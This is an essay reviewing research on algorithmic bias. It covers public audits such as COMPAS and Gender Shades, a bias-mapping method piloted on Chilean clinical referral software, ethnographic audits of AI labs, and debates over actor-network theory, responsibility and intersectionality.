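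A striking example can also mislead people about the size of a problem. When Twitter ran its own larger test, it found that the software favoured White faces over Black ones by 4 percentage points from an equal split. People who had seen only the most popular tweets would have expected a much larger bias. Shaffer Shane presents his explanation as a set of hypotheses from one case, and testing them would require studying both incidents that spread and incidents that did not.

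### Changed, withdrawn or closed again

The follow-up to Gender Shades is the best evidence here that a public audit can improve a product, but Raji and Buolamwini (2023) write in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* that researchers still struggle to understand what audits achieve in the real world. A lower error rate on a test does not show that anyone outside the test is better off. More accurate face analysis may even harm people if it makes unwanted surveillance easier.

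Withdrawing a system is a stronger response, but it does not always result from outside pressure. Amazon built a recruitment program using the CVs of people it had hired over ten years, most of them men, and the program gave women lower scores. Amazon's own staff found the fault. Nino and Lisi report in *Rethinking Bias and Fairness in AI Through the Lens of Gender Studies* that the company tried to reduce the problem, then stopped using the program in 2017. The public did not hear about it until 2018, and outsiders could never test the program.

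The controversy over COMPAS led to a caution on its scores but did not end their use. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep considering the scores at sentencing, provided that they received written warnings about the tool's limits. When a study in the journal *Science Advances* criticised COMPAS in 2018, equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the researchers had wrongly described the risk model as using 137 inputs. The company said that most of these measured a defendant's needs and did not predict risk. Secrecy helps a company in such disputes, because critics have to guess how the product works and the company can then correct them.

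A system's survival is not always bad for the people it is used to assess. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, a study of more than ten thousand court records from Broward County, found that the use of COMPAS scores was associated with less confinement for both Black and White defendants, although racial bias remained. A campaign that ended the use of COMPAS might therefore have led to more people being jailed, depending on what replaced it.

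Outsiders seem to have most influence when they can easily repeat a test and the owner can respond without giving up much. Anyone with a Twitter account could test the cropping software, and Twitter could do without it. Researchers could buy access to face-analysis software, and the companies selling it could retrain their models. By contrast, outsiders could not freely run defendants through COMPAS, and the courts had built it into their procedures. Its developer could also defend it under one mathematical definition of fairness while critics asked for another.

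These cases are famous, however, and people tend to remember disputes that had consequences. Shaffer Shane notes that initiatives such as the AI Incident Database have recorded thousands of incidents. A researcher could draw a random sample and count how many owners changed or withdrew their systems within a year. Comparing incidents that drew wide attention with similar ones that did not would give a better idea of whether publicity made the difference.

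Agencies continue to adopt new prediction systems while giving outsiders little to examine. Michigan's prison department planned to begin testing a new way of classifying prisoners on 1 December 2026, using technology from the non-profit Recidiviz. The classification affects how freely prisoners can move and which programmes they can join. Officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30 per cent more accurate, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the announcement does not explain how they calculated this. An overall figure could not reveal a gap like the one in Broward County, which existed even though COMPAS was about equally good at ranking Black defendants and White defendants by risk. To look for such a gap, an outsider would need each prisoner's classification, race and later record of violence.

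## Mapping bias as a network inside a development team

The people who build a system can use data they already have to look for bias before the system scores anyone, but they still have to decide where to look. Researchers usually assign each kind of bias to a stage of development and give it its own remedy. For example, they assign historical bias to framing the problem, sampling bias to collecting data, and confirmation bias to interpreting the output.

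In *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers*, Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff (2024) call treating biases as separate problems the "isolationist approach". They argue that the long list of problems can overwhelm a small team, and that a bias removed at one stage can return at another. For example, a team might add records from rural clinics because it has too few, then discard every record below a certain length. If rural clinics write short notes, the second decision undoes the first, although each looks sensible by itself.

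Knowing the stage where a bias arises still helps, because similar biases can need different remedies, as in Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical examples of a smile detector and a hiring model. The Bias Network Approach therefore keeps the stages and adds the connections between them.

### Developers, prompters and a map

The approach draws on sociotechnical systems theory, which treats technology and the organisation around it as interdependent. It does not use ANT. *The Bias Network Approach* (Arriagada Bruneau, 2024), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, took the idea of a network from a diagram that shows an organisation as a set of linked social and technical parts.

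The developers, who choose the data and methods, work with a group of prompters from outside their team. The prompters should include someone with technical training in AI as well as people from ethics, philosophy or the social sciences. Before the two groups meet, the developers describe their backgrounds, the project's aims and its data. The prompters read this material and list the biases that researchers most often report at each stage.

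In the session, the prompters go through the stages and ask open questions, such as how the developers' definition of the problem affected the data they collected. They show the list of common biases but avoid suggesting answers or judging the work. If the developers miss something important, the prompters can add it to a separate version of the map.

The map follows the stages of development and shows biases, people's decisions, and material limitations such as a shortage of data, money or staff. Lines between these items stand for direct causes or indirect influences. They lead to outcomes, which are either what the model does before deployment or what the whole system does once people use it. After the session, the developers keep the map up to date and can ask the prompters to come back.

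Arriagada Bruneau regards bias as always undesirable, because even a well-intentioned bias can have unpredicted effects. She therefore separates bias from deliberate design choices. For example, a preference for simple rules would go on the map as a decision, with a line to any bias it caused.

On the map, "sampling bias" is an item that can influence other items. A researcher using ANT would instead describe the hospitals, the records and the engineers, and treat the bias as a result of how they were connected. A line from "limited resources" to "sampling bias" does not identify anyone who could have acted differently, so finding those people depends largely on what the developers say while the prompters draw the line.

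### Chile's hospital waiting lists

Chile guarantees timely care for certain diseases, including most cancers and diabetes. People with other conditions join a general waiting list to see a specialist in a public hospital. In 2017 the average wait was more than 400 days, and over 1.5 million people had referrals pending. In *Automatic Extraction of Nested Entities in Clinical Referrals in Spanish*, Báez, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2022) built software that finds diseases, body parts, medications and other items in the text of these referrals. Health officials could use it to count the people waiting with a particular disease.

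Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues tried their approach on this project after the team had finished the model. They were the prompters themselves: an ethicist, an informatics engineer and a sociologist. They spent two hours interviewing three of the developers: a researcher in applied mathematics, a computer science engineer and a dentist with expertise in medical informatics. They sorted what they heard under 46 codes and mapped the connections. Two of the developers then discussed the results in a 90-minute follow-up.

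One path through the map begins outside the team. The developers had no agreement with the Ministry of Health when they started, and during the pandemic they could not get data elsewhere, so they requested records under Chile's Transparency Law. The law allows an institution to refuse if answering would take too long. "We had to beg", one developer recalled. Of 29 health services, 23 sent a total of more than five million referrals, in whatever form each service kept them.

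Most entries were short, so the developers annotated only entries of more than 100 characters. This left 107,235 of 994,946 distinct diagnostic entries, or about 11 per cent. Dental entries tend to be shorter than medical ones, so the rule excluded them more often. The developers also wanted similar numbers of medical and dental referrals, partly because many people were waiting for dental care and partly because they had a dentist on the team and, as one developer remembered thinking, "We need to use that."

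Dental referrals made up 12 per cent of the data but 41 per cent of the 5,000 referrals in the ground truth. Relative to their numbers in the data, the team was about five times as likely to include a dental referral as a medical one:

(2,067 ÷ 2,933) ÷ (12 ÷ 88) ≈ 5.2.

These two decisions had opposite effects, so anyone who examined only one could choose the wrong remedy. A developer who looked at the percentages might remove dental referrals to restore the original balance. But all the dental entries in the ground truth are long, so the model may do badly on the short entries that are common in dentistry, and removing long ones would not help.

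### A good score and a weak spot

The developers judged their model by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items marked by the model that are correct. Recall is the share of the items it should have marked that it did mark. If precision is *P* and recall is *R*,

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

The score is low if either precision or recall is low. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.45, although their ordinary average is 0.6. The Chilean model scored 80.27 out of 100, well above the team's simpler comparison model. One developer said that the best performance was "the only thing we truly cared about".

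The same developer said the model got gynaecological referrals right only about a third of the time. As in the early tests of face analysis, a high overall score can hide such a failure. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items in a test come from gynaecology, and the model marks the right number of items in each field. Raising its F1 score in gynaecology from 0.34 to 0.84 would then add only 2.5 points out of 100 to the overall score, so a team that tracks only the overall score has little reason to work on gynaecology.

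The developer consulted some doctors and blamed the way people write these referrals. Midwives or nurses write most of them and often do not state a diagnosis. The developer added that male doctors tend to underestimate symptoms and write expressions such as "the region" instead of the clinical term. If so, habits of speaking about women's bodies were in the data before any engineer saw it.

Nobody tested this explanation, and no midwife, gynaecologist or patient took part in the sessions. A midwife might have explained the wording differently. The map contains only what the developers mentioned, so it has the same weakness as Callon's scallop study.

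### Professional bias

Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues call the developers' focus on technical performance "professional bias", a habit of thought acquired through training and work. They borrow the ethicist Michael Davis's idea of "microscopic vision". An engineer, like someone at a microscope, sees details that others miss but not the rest of the room. Davis thinks engineers can correct this by looking up. The thesis extends the idea to other professions, including the doctors and midwives who write the referrals.

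The Chilean developers resembled the engineers who gave technical definitions of bias in interviews with Erbay and Joyce, but criticised their own outlook when asked about it. One wondered how the best metric would help "the lady waiting for medical care to fix her eyesight".

Training may be only part of the explanation, since one of the three interviewees was a dentist. Elsewhere in the thesis, a developer says their paper had amounted to improving performance by the "1% we needed", which suggests that publication requirements may also matter. If reviewers expect such an improvement, a team of sociologists who wanted to publish the same kind of model would also have to pursue the F1 score. Changing what reviewers ask for might then achieve more than teaching engineers to look beyond that score.

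### What the pilot leaves open

The sessions took little time, about eight hours for each prompter and three for the developers. The developers said that the map helped them keep track of connections that would otherwise have overwhelmed them. But the pilot covered one finished project, and no hospital was routinely using the model. Nobody changed the model and measured whether its bias fell. The people who invented the approach also ran the sessions and evaluated them, which may have made the developers more polite.

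The pilot also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the map itself mattered. One developer thought the best part was having an outsider ask questions. A conversation without a map might have worked just as well. Researchers could test this by giving some teams the full approach, others the same conversation without a map, and others a checklist of biases. They could compare what each team changed and how well the resulting models worked for different groups of people.

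The same developer suggested publishing the maps so that readers would know about biases the team could not remove. Publishing them could be useful even if no hospital adopts the model, because other researchers already use its ground truth. *ClinText-SP and RigoBERTa Clinical* (2025) includes the referrals in a collection of Spanish medical texts, and *Nested Named Entity Recognition in Plasma Physics Research Articles* (2026) uses them to test a method designed for physics papers. Researchers could learn from a map that a method that scores well on these referrals may not do so on shorter ones.

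### An ethnographer in the laboratory

One of the Chilean developers said of the mix of medical and dental records that "we did not make any conscious decisions about it". Prompters who arrive after the work is finished cannot recover reasons that nobody had at the time, but an ethnographer who is already observing the team may notice such a choice as it happens.

In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu proposes using ethnography as a form of audit. The article describes an "AI lab study" (Jaton's term) in the tradition of fieldwork that Latour and Woolgar helped establish. From October to December 2023, Wu followed the AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that provides diplomacy training. The lab was improving a system that transcribes and summarises international conferences.

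To write instructions for the software, the lab had to decide what a summary is. A linguist taught the staff to break a conversation into questions and answers, and a debater taught them to divide each answer into key points and supporting facts. The foundation's lead reporter, who had covered the same annual event for years, wanted to know only what speakers were saying for the first time. With different advisers, the lab might have built software that kept different parts of a speech.

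The lab's manager worried that the system might confuse a politician's personal opinion with a country's official position, because it searched for passages with similar meanings and could miss their context. The manager described this as a performance problem, but Wu argues that it was also an ethical one because users could believe a false answer. Wu also argues that every design decision is both technical and ethical. The lab had added a button that showed users the passages behind each answer.

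Calling the problem technical did little harm in this case, because confusing the two positions makes an answer worse by almost anyone's standard. The same habit was riskier in Chile, where failures in gynaecology could have little effect on the overall score. Auditors therefore need to check whether a team's performance measure would reflect the harm in question.

Wu wants social scientists or ethicists to work inside labs and keep "ethnographic audit trails", which are dated records of decisions, the alternatives and the circumstances. Programmers already keep automatic logs of code changes, but these mostly leave out the surrounding discussions. A trail could also supply the records for Jaton's plots of a team's hesitations, and prompters could check developers' memories against it.

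Nobody has yet tested these trails. A lab makes more small decisions than one person can follow, and many companies would refuse to let an observer in. Wu had access as a paid intern who could write some code, and helped design the summaries while studying how the lab designed them. Wu found that people with more programming skill gained more access. An auditor who has to be useful to stay may hesitate to criticise. The study did not measure social bias, so it shows how an observer can record decisions but not whether the records would make a system fairer.

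### From finding a bias to fixing it

In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 people in the Netherlands who use machine learning in public health research. Of these, 84 per cent said they would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy to improve fairness. Yet 72 per cent did little or nothing to reduce bias in their work, and 81 per cent did little or nothing to monitor fairness. Only 14 per cent used fairness metrics, while 52 per cent discussed bias informally.

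Reluctance to give up accuracy does not seem to be the main obstacle, although respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to a trade-off in a questionnaire. About half said that their organisation had no training in fairness, and none kept up with the subject through internal training. Altamirano and colleagues conclude that individuals know about fairness but their organisations have not made it routine. The answers are self-reported, and the sample cannot show how common these practices are among Dutch researchers.

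Even specialists have trouble making time for such work. In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who studied fair AI. They used the sociologist Joan Fujimura's idea of a "doable" problem rather than ANT. A problem is doable when researchers can align their experiments, their laboratory and the demands of the outside world.

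One interviewee had worked with a bank on a fair credit-scoring model. In theory, the researchers could have built several models to predict default over different periods and let each user choose one, but the bank could not afford to build and maintain them all. Another interviewee said that projects typically end before anyone tests the software with real users. A third described planning research around the available staff "because they are there", much as the Chilean team had planned around its dentist.

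Legal pressure sometimes made fairness work easier to fund. One interviewee said an insurance company wanted to be ready for future legislation, though it did not necessarily consider its current practice unfair. The interviews took place in 2022, before the European Union adopted its AI Act, so companies there may now have stronger reasons to fund such work.

A team could use a map to separate what it can change from what it needs others to change, although the map does not give the team money or authority. The table does this for the Chilean project and adds a possible test for each item. The pilot did not include such tests.

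| Possible source of bias | Who could change it | How to test its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six health services supplied no data | The services or the ministry | Try the model on referrals from those services |
| The ground truth contains only long entries | The developers | Annotate some short entries and try the model on them |
| Dental referrals are 41 per cent of the ground truth | The developers | Train another model with 12 per cent and compare the two |
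| Gynaecological referrals use vague wording | Midwives, nurses and doctors | Compare results according to who wrote the referral |
| One F1 score covers all specialties | The developers | Publish a score for each specialty |

The last change would take almost no effort, since the developers already knew how the model performed in gynaecology. Annotating short entries would take more of the doctors' and dentist's time. To get the missing data, the developers would have to go back to the six services that had supplied none, which could still legally refuse.

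## Disputes over power, responsibility and explanation

The women whose referrals the Chilean model misread took no part in the mapping sessions. Critics of ANT have long argued that researchers who follow a system's builders will overlook such people. They also object that calling a dataset or a model an actor gives its makers an excuse, and that ANT describes how a system came about without explaining it.

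### Who scrapes off the onions

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star raised the first of these objections as a sympathetic critic, and Law lists her among the writers associated with ANT. Her essay on being allergic to onions appeared in Law's edited collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). Late for a meeting, she once stopped at a McDonald's and asked for a hamburger without onions. She waited 45 minutes while other customers were served almost at once, and at another branch she waited half an hour. On her next visit to a fast-food restaurant, she ordered the same as everyone else, took an extra plastic knife and scraped off the onions herself.

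McDonald's can be studied as a stable network that coordinates suppliers, kitchens and customers, but Star argues that such a network "is only stable for some". For Star, who cannot eat onions, it was "a source of chaos and trouble". She also did a small task that kept the queue moving but that nobody would count as part of the company's work. McDonald's added salad bars once enough dieters wanted them, but people who cannot eat onions are too few to affect the menu.

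Star therefore wants researchers to begin by asking who benefits. She applies this question to Latour's essay on the door-closer. In an early version, Latour wrote that a technologist could call the device a success by setting aside maintenance and "the few sectors of population that are discriminated against". Star sees no reason for researchers to do the same. She accepts Latour's reply to earlier critics that describing people and things in the same terms does not mean ignoring who can get through the door. But she objects that ANT researchers usually start with the person who builds the network, such as Louis Pasteur in Latour's best-known history, and credit that person with the work of technicians, secretaries and wives.

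Software can impose burdens like Star's. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, recall that in 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America because its algorithm did not recognise their names as real. Suppose 100 of a website's 10,000 users have such names, and each spends three hours proving who they are. The total is 300 hours, or an average of 1.8 minutes per user. A company that looked only at the average would see hardly any problem, although the whole burden falls on 1 per cent of its users.

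Adding more options helps, but Star doubts it can ever be enough. She imagines a McDonald's with kosher kitchens, organic farms and free lunches for the poor, which she still walks past after joining a league to protect small family businesses. People belong to several groups at once and keep joining new ones, so a company that adds every name it has missed will still meet users whose names are not on its list.

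In 1993, the political theorist Langdon Winner made a related criticism of social constructivism, a family of approaches that explains technology by the social groups that shape it. He asked who decides which groups are relevant, and what happens to people who have no say in a technology but have to live with it. He also accused social constructivists of refusing to judge whether a technology was good or bad.

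*The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* (Aibar, 1996) answered an earlier version of this argument. Aibar argues that researchers can prefer one machine to another without assuming that the one that succeeded was the best. He adds that less powerful groups usually know what they want, and need practical resources more than moral advice from experts. If people without technical training have already helped to shape technology, other groups can do so too, at any stage of its development. Aibar concedes that the field has paid too little explicit attention to politics.

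This answers the charge of indifference better than the charge of omission, since a researcher cannot help a group that nobody has noticed. Star's remedy is more useful because it changes where the research starts. A researcher studying the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined could begin with a very ill patient who was never offered extra appointments. But this patient may never have heard of the programme, in which case she could not lead the researcher to the software. Obermeyer and colleagues found such patients by comparing thousands of records, but those records left out anyone without insurance.

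### Bias or power

Miceli, Posada and Yang think that the word "bias" can draw attention away from the people in charge. An engineer who regards Facebook's rejection of Indigenous names as bias will add such names to the training data. Miceli and her colleagues do not think this is wrong, but it leaves open who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs a real-name rule at all. They recommend "studying up", the anthropologist Laura Nader's term for research on powerful people and institutions. Here, that would mean investigating clients, working conditions and business aims before looking for prejudice in individual labellers.

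Miceli, Posada and Yang mainly criticise research that tries to correct labellers' personal biases. This research assumes that each item has one true answer, that labellers are free to depart from it, and that their own judgement makes the data worse. Miceli's fieldwork contradicts the assumption that labellers are free, since workers who departed from a client's answers risked losing their pay. Miceli, Posada and Yang also warn that removing a bias can do harm, for example if more accurate face recognition helps the police watch Black communities even more closely.

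However, they also write that "data always remains biased", because every dataset expresses somebody's view of the world. In that sense, calling a dataset biased no longer distinguishes it from a better one. The word "power" can become just as vague. Clients have power over labellers in nearly every labelling job, but some jobs produce much more harmful labels than others. Measuring bias can also give outsiders some power. A measured gap persuaded the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm to try another target.

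ANT's best reply is that power is something to explain. Law treats it as an effect of how people and materials are arranged, not as a cause that a researcher can cite without explaining it. He writes that Napoleons are no different in kind from small-time hustlers, so a researcher should find out how they became so much bigger. He accepts that the powerful and the wretched really do differ, but looks for the differences in the methods and materials each can use. He also asks how a centre comes to "speak for and profit from" the efforts of people elsewhere.

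In the labelling industry, a client depends on written rules, and on platforms that can withhold pay, to make workers apply its view of what counts as hateful. Describing these arrangements also suggests where somebody could intervene. For example, a law that made platforms pay out any balance, however small, would remove one of the client's holds over the workers.

But the client did not create the poverty that left many Venezuelan workers with little choice but to accept the platforms' rules. To explain that poverty, a researcher has to follow the connections beyond the client and the platform into Venezuela's economic history.

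### Can capitalism join the network?

Erbay and Joyce do not think ANT can account for the wider setting on its own. They cite critics who accuse it of reducing society to interactions between actors and neglecting that setting, so they added capitalism and Western imperialism to their study of music engineers.

Callon and Latour objected to this kind of step in the 1981 essay that began ANT. According to *Networks*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, they complained that sociologists change their framework when they turn from small actors to large ones. They wanted researchers to use one framework for both and to explain how the large actors became large. By this standard, an ANT study can describe capitalism as a set of traceable connections, but not as a force behind them.

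Erbay and Joyce use it in both ways. Some of their evidence is about connections, such as streaming services paying for background music. When they asked a doctoral student about paying the musicians whose work trains the software, he answered, "Who's going to pay the musicians? Me? I don't get paid either!" A researcher could follow the money from the streaming service to the developer and show that it never reaches the musicians. That would be an ANT analysis, and it would also support a definite claim about capitalism.

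Elsewhere, they explain the engineers' concern with efficiency by calling efficiency a founding value of capitalism. The interviews cannot support this explanation. Soviet engineers also pursued efficiency, so a wish to save time is not by itself evidence of capitalism's influence. A better test would compare engineers who have a product to sell with engineers who have only a public grant, but the sample included only five people from the private sector, too few for a reliable comparison.

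The addition is therefore partly ANT and partly a separate theory. Researchers may combine the two, but they need separate evidence for the second. Erbay and Joyce say they had to extend ANT because it does not address whether things have a political character. This is unfair to Latour, whose essay on the door is about how a mechanism can discriminate. Their objection applies better to the origins of such mechanisms, since Latour does not investigate why so many buildings have doors that frail people cannot open.

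### If things act, who answers for them?

In the early 1990s, sociologists of science in Britain and France argued over whether to describe people and things in the same terms. Star summarises the British side as holding that there is and should be a moral divide between people and machines, and that removing it dehumanises people. Collins and Yearley gave the best-known version of the British case in their 1992 essay *Epistemological Chicken*, although they were more concerned with knowledge than with morals. They thought their colleagues were competing to hold the most radical position, like players of chicken, who prove their nerve by staying in the road as a car approaches.

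They argued that sociologists had gained their independence from scientists by treating claims about nature as something to explain. A sociologist who writes that scallops refused to anchor gives up this independence, because he has to take a marine biologist's word for it or do the marine biology himself, probably without the skill to do it well. A method that looked radical would return authority to the scientists.

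Callon and Latour replied in the same volume. They said their critics imagined a single scale with nature at one end and society at the other, so that giving more credit to things meant giving less to people. They wanted to explain how people came to separate nature from society. During a controversy, scientists also disagree about what things do, so a sociologist who follows all of them is not deferring to a single authority.

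The British objection still applies to some accounts of AI. If an engineer says that a model picked up a prejudice from its data, and a sociologist then writes that the dataset acted, the sociologist may only be restating the engineer's claim. But software is easier to test than scallops. Rabbi and colleagues could run AI-written programs themselves, so they did not have to rely on the developers to tell them what the programs would do. Outsiders still depend on a company's engineers when the company refuses them access.

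Law answers the moral question by distinguishing an analytical stance from an ethical one, which leaves people's duties unchanged. If he is right, ANT excuses nobody, but a researcher needs something besides ANT to decide who should fix a biased system.

### Duties that developers pass on

Engineers can disclaim responsibility for a result without drawing on sociological theory. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI. Many thought that the questions in these guidelines were not theirs to answer. They expected the next person in the supply chain to think about harm, or assumed that the previous one already had. Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can build without knowing much about the rest. They recommend that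 engineers take responsibility for what they can see and affect from their own position, an idea they take from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman.

Involving more companies in a model's development protects people only if each company acts as though nobody else will check for faults. Suppose a model passes through three companies, and each would catch a certain fault half the time if it checked. If all three check independently, the fault gets through one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). If each leaves the checking to the others, the fault gets through every time.

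*Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports similar reasoning in health care. The researchers interviewed 72 people, including 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts, 10 developers and 7 entrepreneurs. Most interviewees regarded algorithmic bias as a problem, but a small group denied that it affected medicine or their own country. One developer said, "An image is just an image." A clinician argued that a rib fracture is the same whatever the patient's skin colour.

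Another small group admitted that AI was biased but excused it, for instance because doctors are biased too. One developer in this group said, "we're using the data we can get." Some developers and entrepreneurs reasoned that they had no obligation to correct bias they had not intended. Other interviewees, mainly developers and data scientists, agreed that somebody should act but thought the job belonged to people outside science and technology.

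The evidence contradicts those who denied the problem. Aquino and colleagues cite an algorithm for diagnosing skin cancer that was about half as accurate on African American patients, because its developers had trained it mostly on images of lighter skin. They also cite research showing that patients from racial minorities in the United States are more likely to attend hospitals with poorer imaging equipment, so their scans may be less clear even if a fracture looks the same in everyone.

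Aquino and colleagues answer those who excused the bias by drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who separates responsibility from fault. In Fricker's view, people are responsible for what they should have known and for what they ought to be able to control, even if they are not to blame. A developer who inherits a skewed dataset did not cause the skew, but still has some say in how the model is finished and sold.

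It is harder to decide what a developer ought to be able to control. A small company may be unable to get more representative scans, but it can be honest about the ones it has. One clinician in the study wanted researchers to report, for example, that an algorithm is good at reading the chest X-rays of white men over 70, and not simply that it is good at reading chest X-rays.

The study shows that some people in the industry hold these views, but not how many, because the researchers recruited participants through Twitter, mailing lists and direct invitations, and chose them for variety.

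### Where the bias is and who is responsible

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Stinson (2022) says that people who argue about biased algorithms often confuse the question of where in a system the bias occurs with the question of who, if anyone, is responsible for it. The title comes from a slogan that British students shouted in 2020 when an algorithm replaced their exams.

Stinson gives an example from Toronto, where school boards in 2020 sorted pupils into online classes by surname. The boards were slow to hire teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. The overwhelming majority of pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese Canadian. In American census data from 2000, surnames beginning with X, Y or Z were about nine times as common among Asian people and Pacific Islanders as among White people (6.8 per cent against 0.75 per cent).

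In the Toronto case, the bias came from using an alphabetical rule when there were too few teachers. The list of names was accurate, so there was nothing in it to correct. Identifying the source of the bias does not settle whether the school boards were at fault. Stinson uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is overlooking a risk that one should have noticed. Stinson places the case in a grey area because it is hard to say whether the boards should have foreseen the result. They would have no excuse for doing the same again the following year, even though the source of the bias would be unchanged.

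A researcher using ANT could describe the alphabet, the class lists and the hiring delay as actors, since each made a difference. Deciding who was responsible would then mean asking which actors could have known about the risk and acted on it. The alphabet could do neither, while the boards could have filled the classes in random order. Calling a thing an actor therefore takes no responsibility away from people, and may even give them more, because an engineer who knows that a dataset affects the outcome has less excuse for not examining it.

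### Four explanations of one algorithm

Latour's own remarks encourage the complaint that ANT only describes. In a passage that *Networks* quotes, he calls a network "an indicator of the quality of a text", meaning how well a researcher has described the relations among actors. A critic may fairly ask how a reader could tell that a well-written description was wrong. Law replies that ANT is for answering "how" questions. Such an answer can also explain an outcome if the researcher gives evidence that the outcome would have differed without a particular connection.

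Such an account can also expose circular reasoning. Aibar points out that people decide whether a machine works while developing it, so the fact that it works cannot explain why they chose it. Similarly, the actuaries who compared health algorithms had already taken cost as the thing to predict, so high scores in their comparison cannot explain why the industry chose to predict cost.

The hospital algorithm shows how ANT differs from rival explanations. One explanation is that structural racism makes care unequal, and software trained on spending will reproduce that inequality whoever builds it. Another is that contracts gave hospitals a reason to predict costs. A causal statistical account attributes the gap to the choice of cost as the prediction target, regardless of motive. A researcher using ANT would ask what kept that target in place. The table lists an observation that would favour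 each account.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Structural racism | Doctors examine a random sample of patients and find more undiagnosed illness among the Black patients |
| Costs and incentives | Hospitals switch to a health-based score soon after their contracts stop penalising high costs |
| Causal statistics | Researchers change only the target in randomly chosen hospitals, and the gap narrows by about the same amount in each |
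| ANT | Hospitals keep the cost score after their contracts change, because their reports and other software depend on it |

The second and fourth observations conflict, and following hospitals through a change of contract would test which one holds. The third experiment could also help to judge ANT. If the new target narrowed the gap in some hospitals but not in others, researchers would have to find out what staff did with the scores, which would justify fieldwork. If the effect was the same everywhere, a detailed description of each hospital would add little. The first observation would matter to all sides because it would mean that even counting recorded illnesses understates what Black patients need.

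So far, the causal account has the best support, although Obermeyer and colleagues tested new prediction targets on past records, not in working hospitals. The structural account is still needed to explain why equally ill patients had different costs. The incentive account is weaker, because organisations without a commercial motive also chose to predict cost. The ANT account has the least direct evidence, and its claim that an alliance kept cost as the target remains a hypothesis.

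The structural account also makes patterns across cases easier to see. Aquino and colleagues mention the hospital algorithm, the skin cancer software and the unequal quality of scans together. These systems had different makers and different technical faults, but Black patients fared worse each time. Someone who described each network separately might never notice the pattern.

### The same complaint under another theory

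People who build AI often tell interviewers that they are short of time, and researchers explain this in different ways. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who work on AI design, development or governance. The interviewees traced bias to historical inequality, to design assumptions that exclude people, and to organisations that put speed before ethical reflection. Several wanted binding rules like the European Union's AI Act, because without them each company decides for itself what fairness means.

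Malone-Gawu interprets such accounts through cognitive science and intersectionality, a theory of how characteristics such as race, gender and class combine to shape people's treatment. Under pressure, people rely on mental shortcuts. A developer may, for example, prefer a model that confirms what he already believes. The music engineers were also in a hurry, but Erbay and Joyce attribute their hurry to capitalism. A researcher using ANT would look at the deadline, the ready-made dataset and the coding assistant that made the deadline achievable.

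Interviews alone cannot show which explanation is right, because all three fit what the engineers said. An experiment could help distinguish between two of them. Researchers could ask some teams to list reasons why their model might be wrong, and give others a different dataset with the same deadline. If the list alone made the finished models fairer, mental shortcuts would be a good explanation. If only the new dataset made a difference, it would be more useful to study how teams get their data.

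Intersectionality also leads researchers to make comparisons that ANT does not suggest. Suppose a program shortlists 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 White men and 60 of 100 White women. It has shortlisted half of each sex and half of each race. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would find no difference, although a Black woman's chances are a third lower than a Black man's. Star quotes the feminist scholar Donna Haraway's complaint that "there is no compelling account of race and sex at the same time". Buolamwini and Gebru made this kind of comparison when they tested face-analysis software on darker-skinned women as a separate group.
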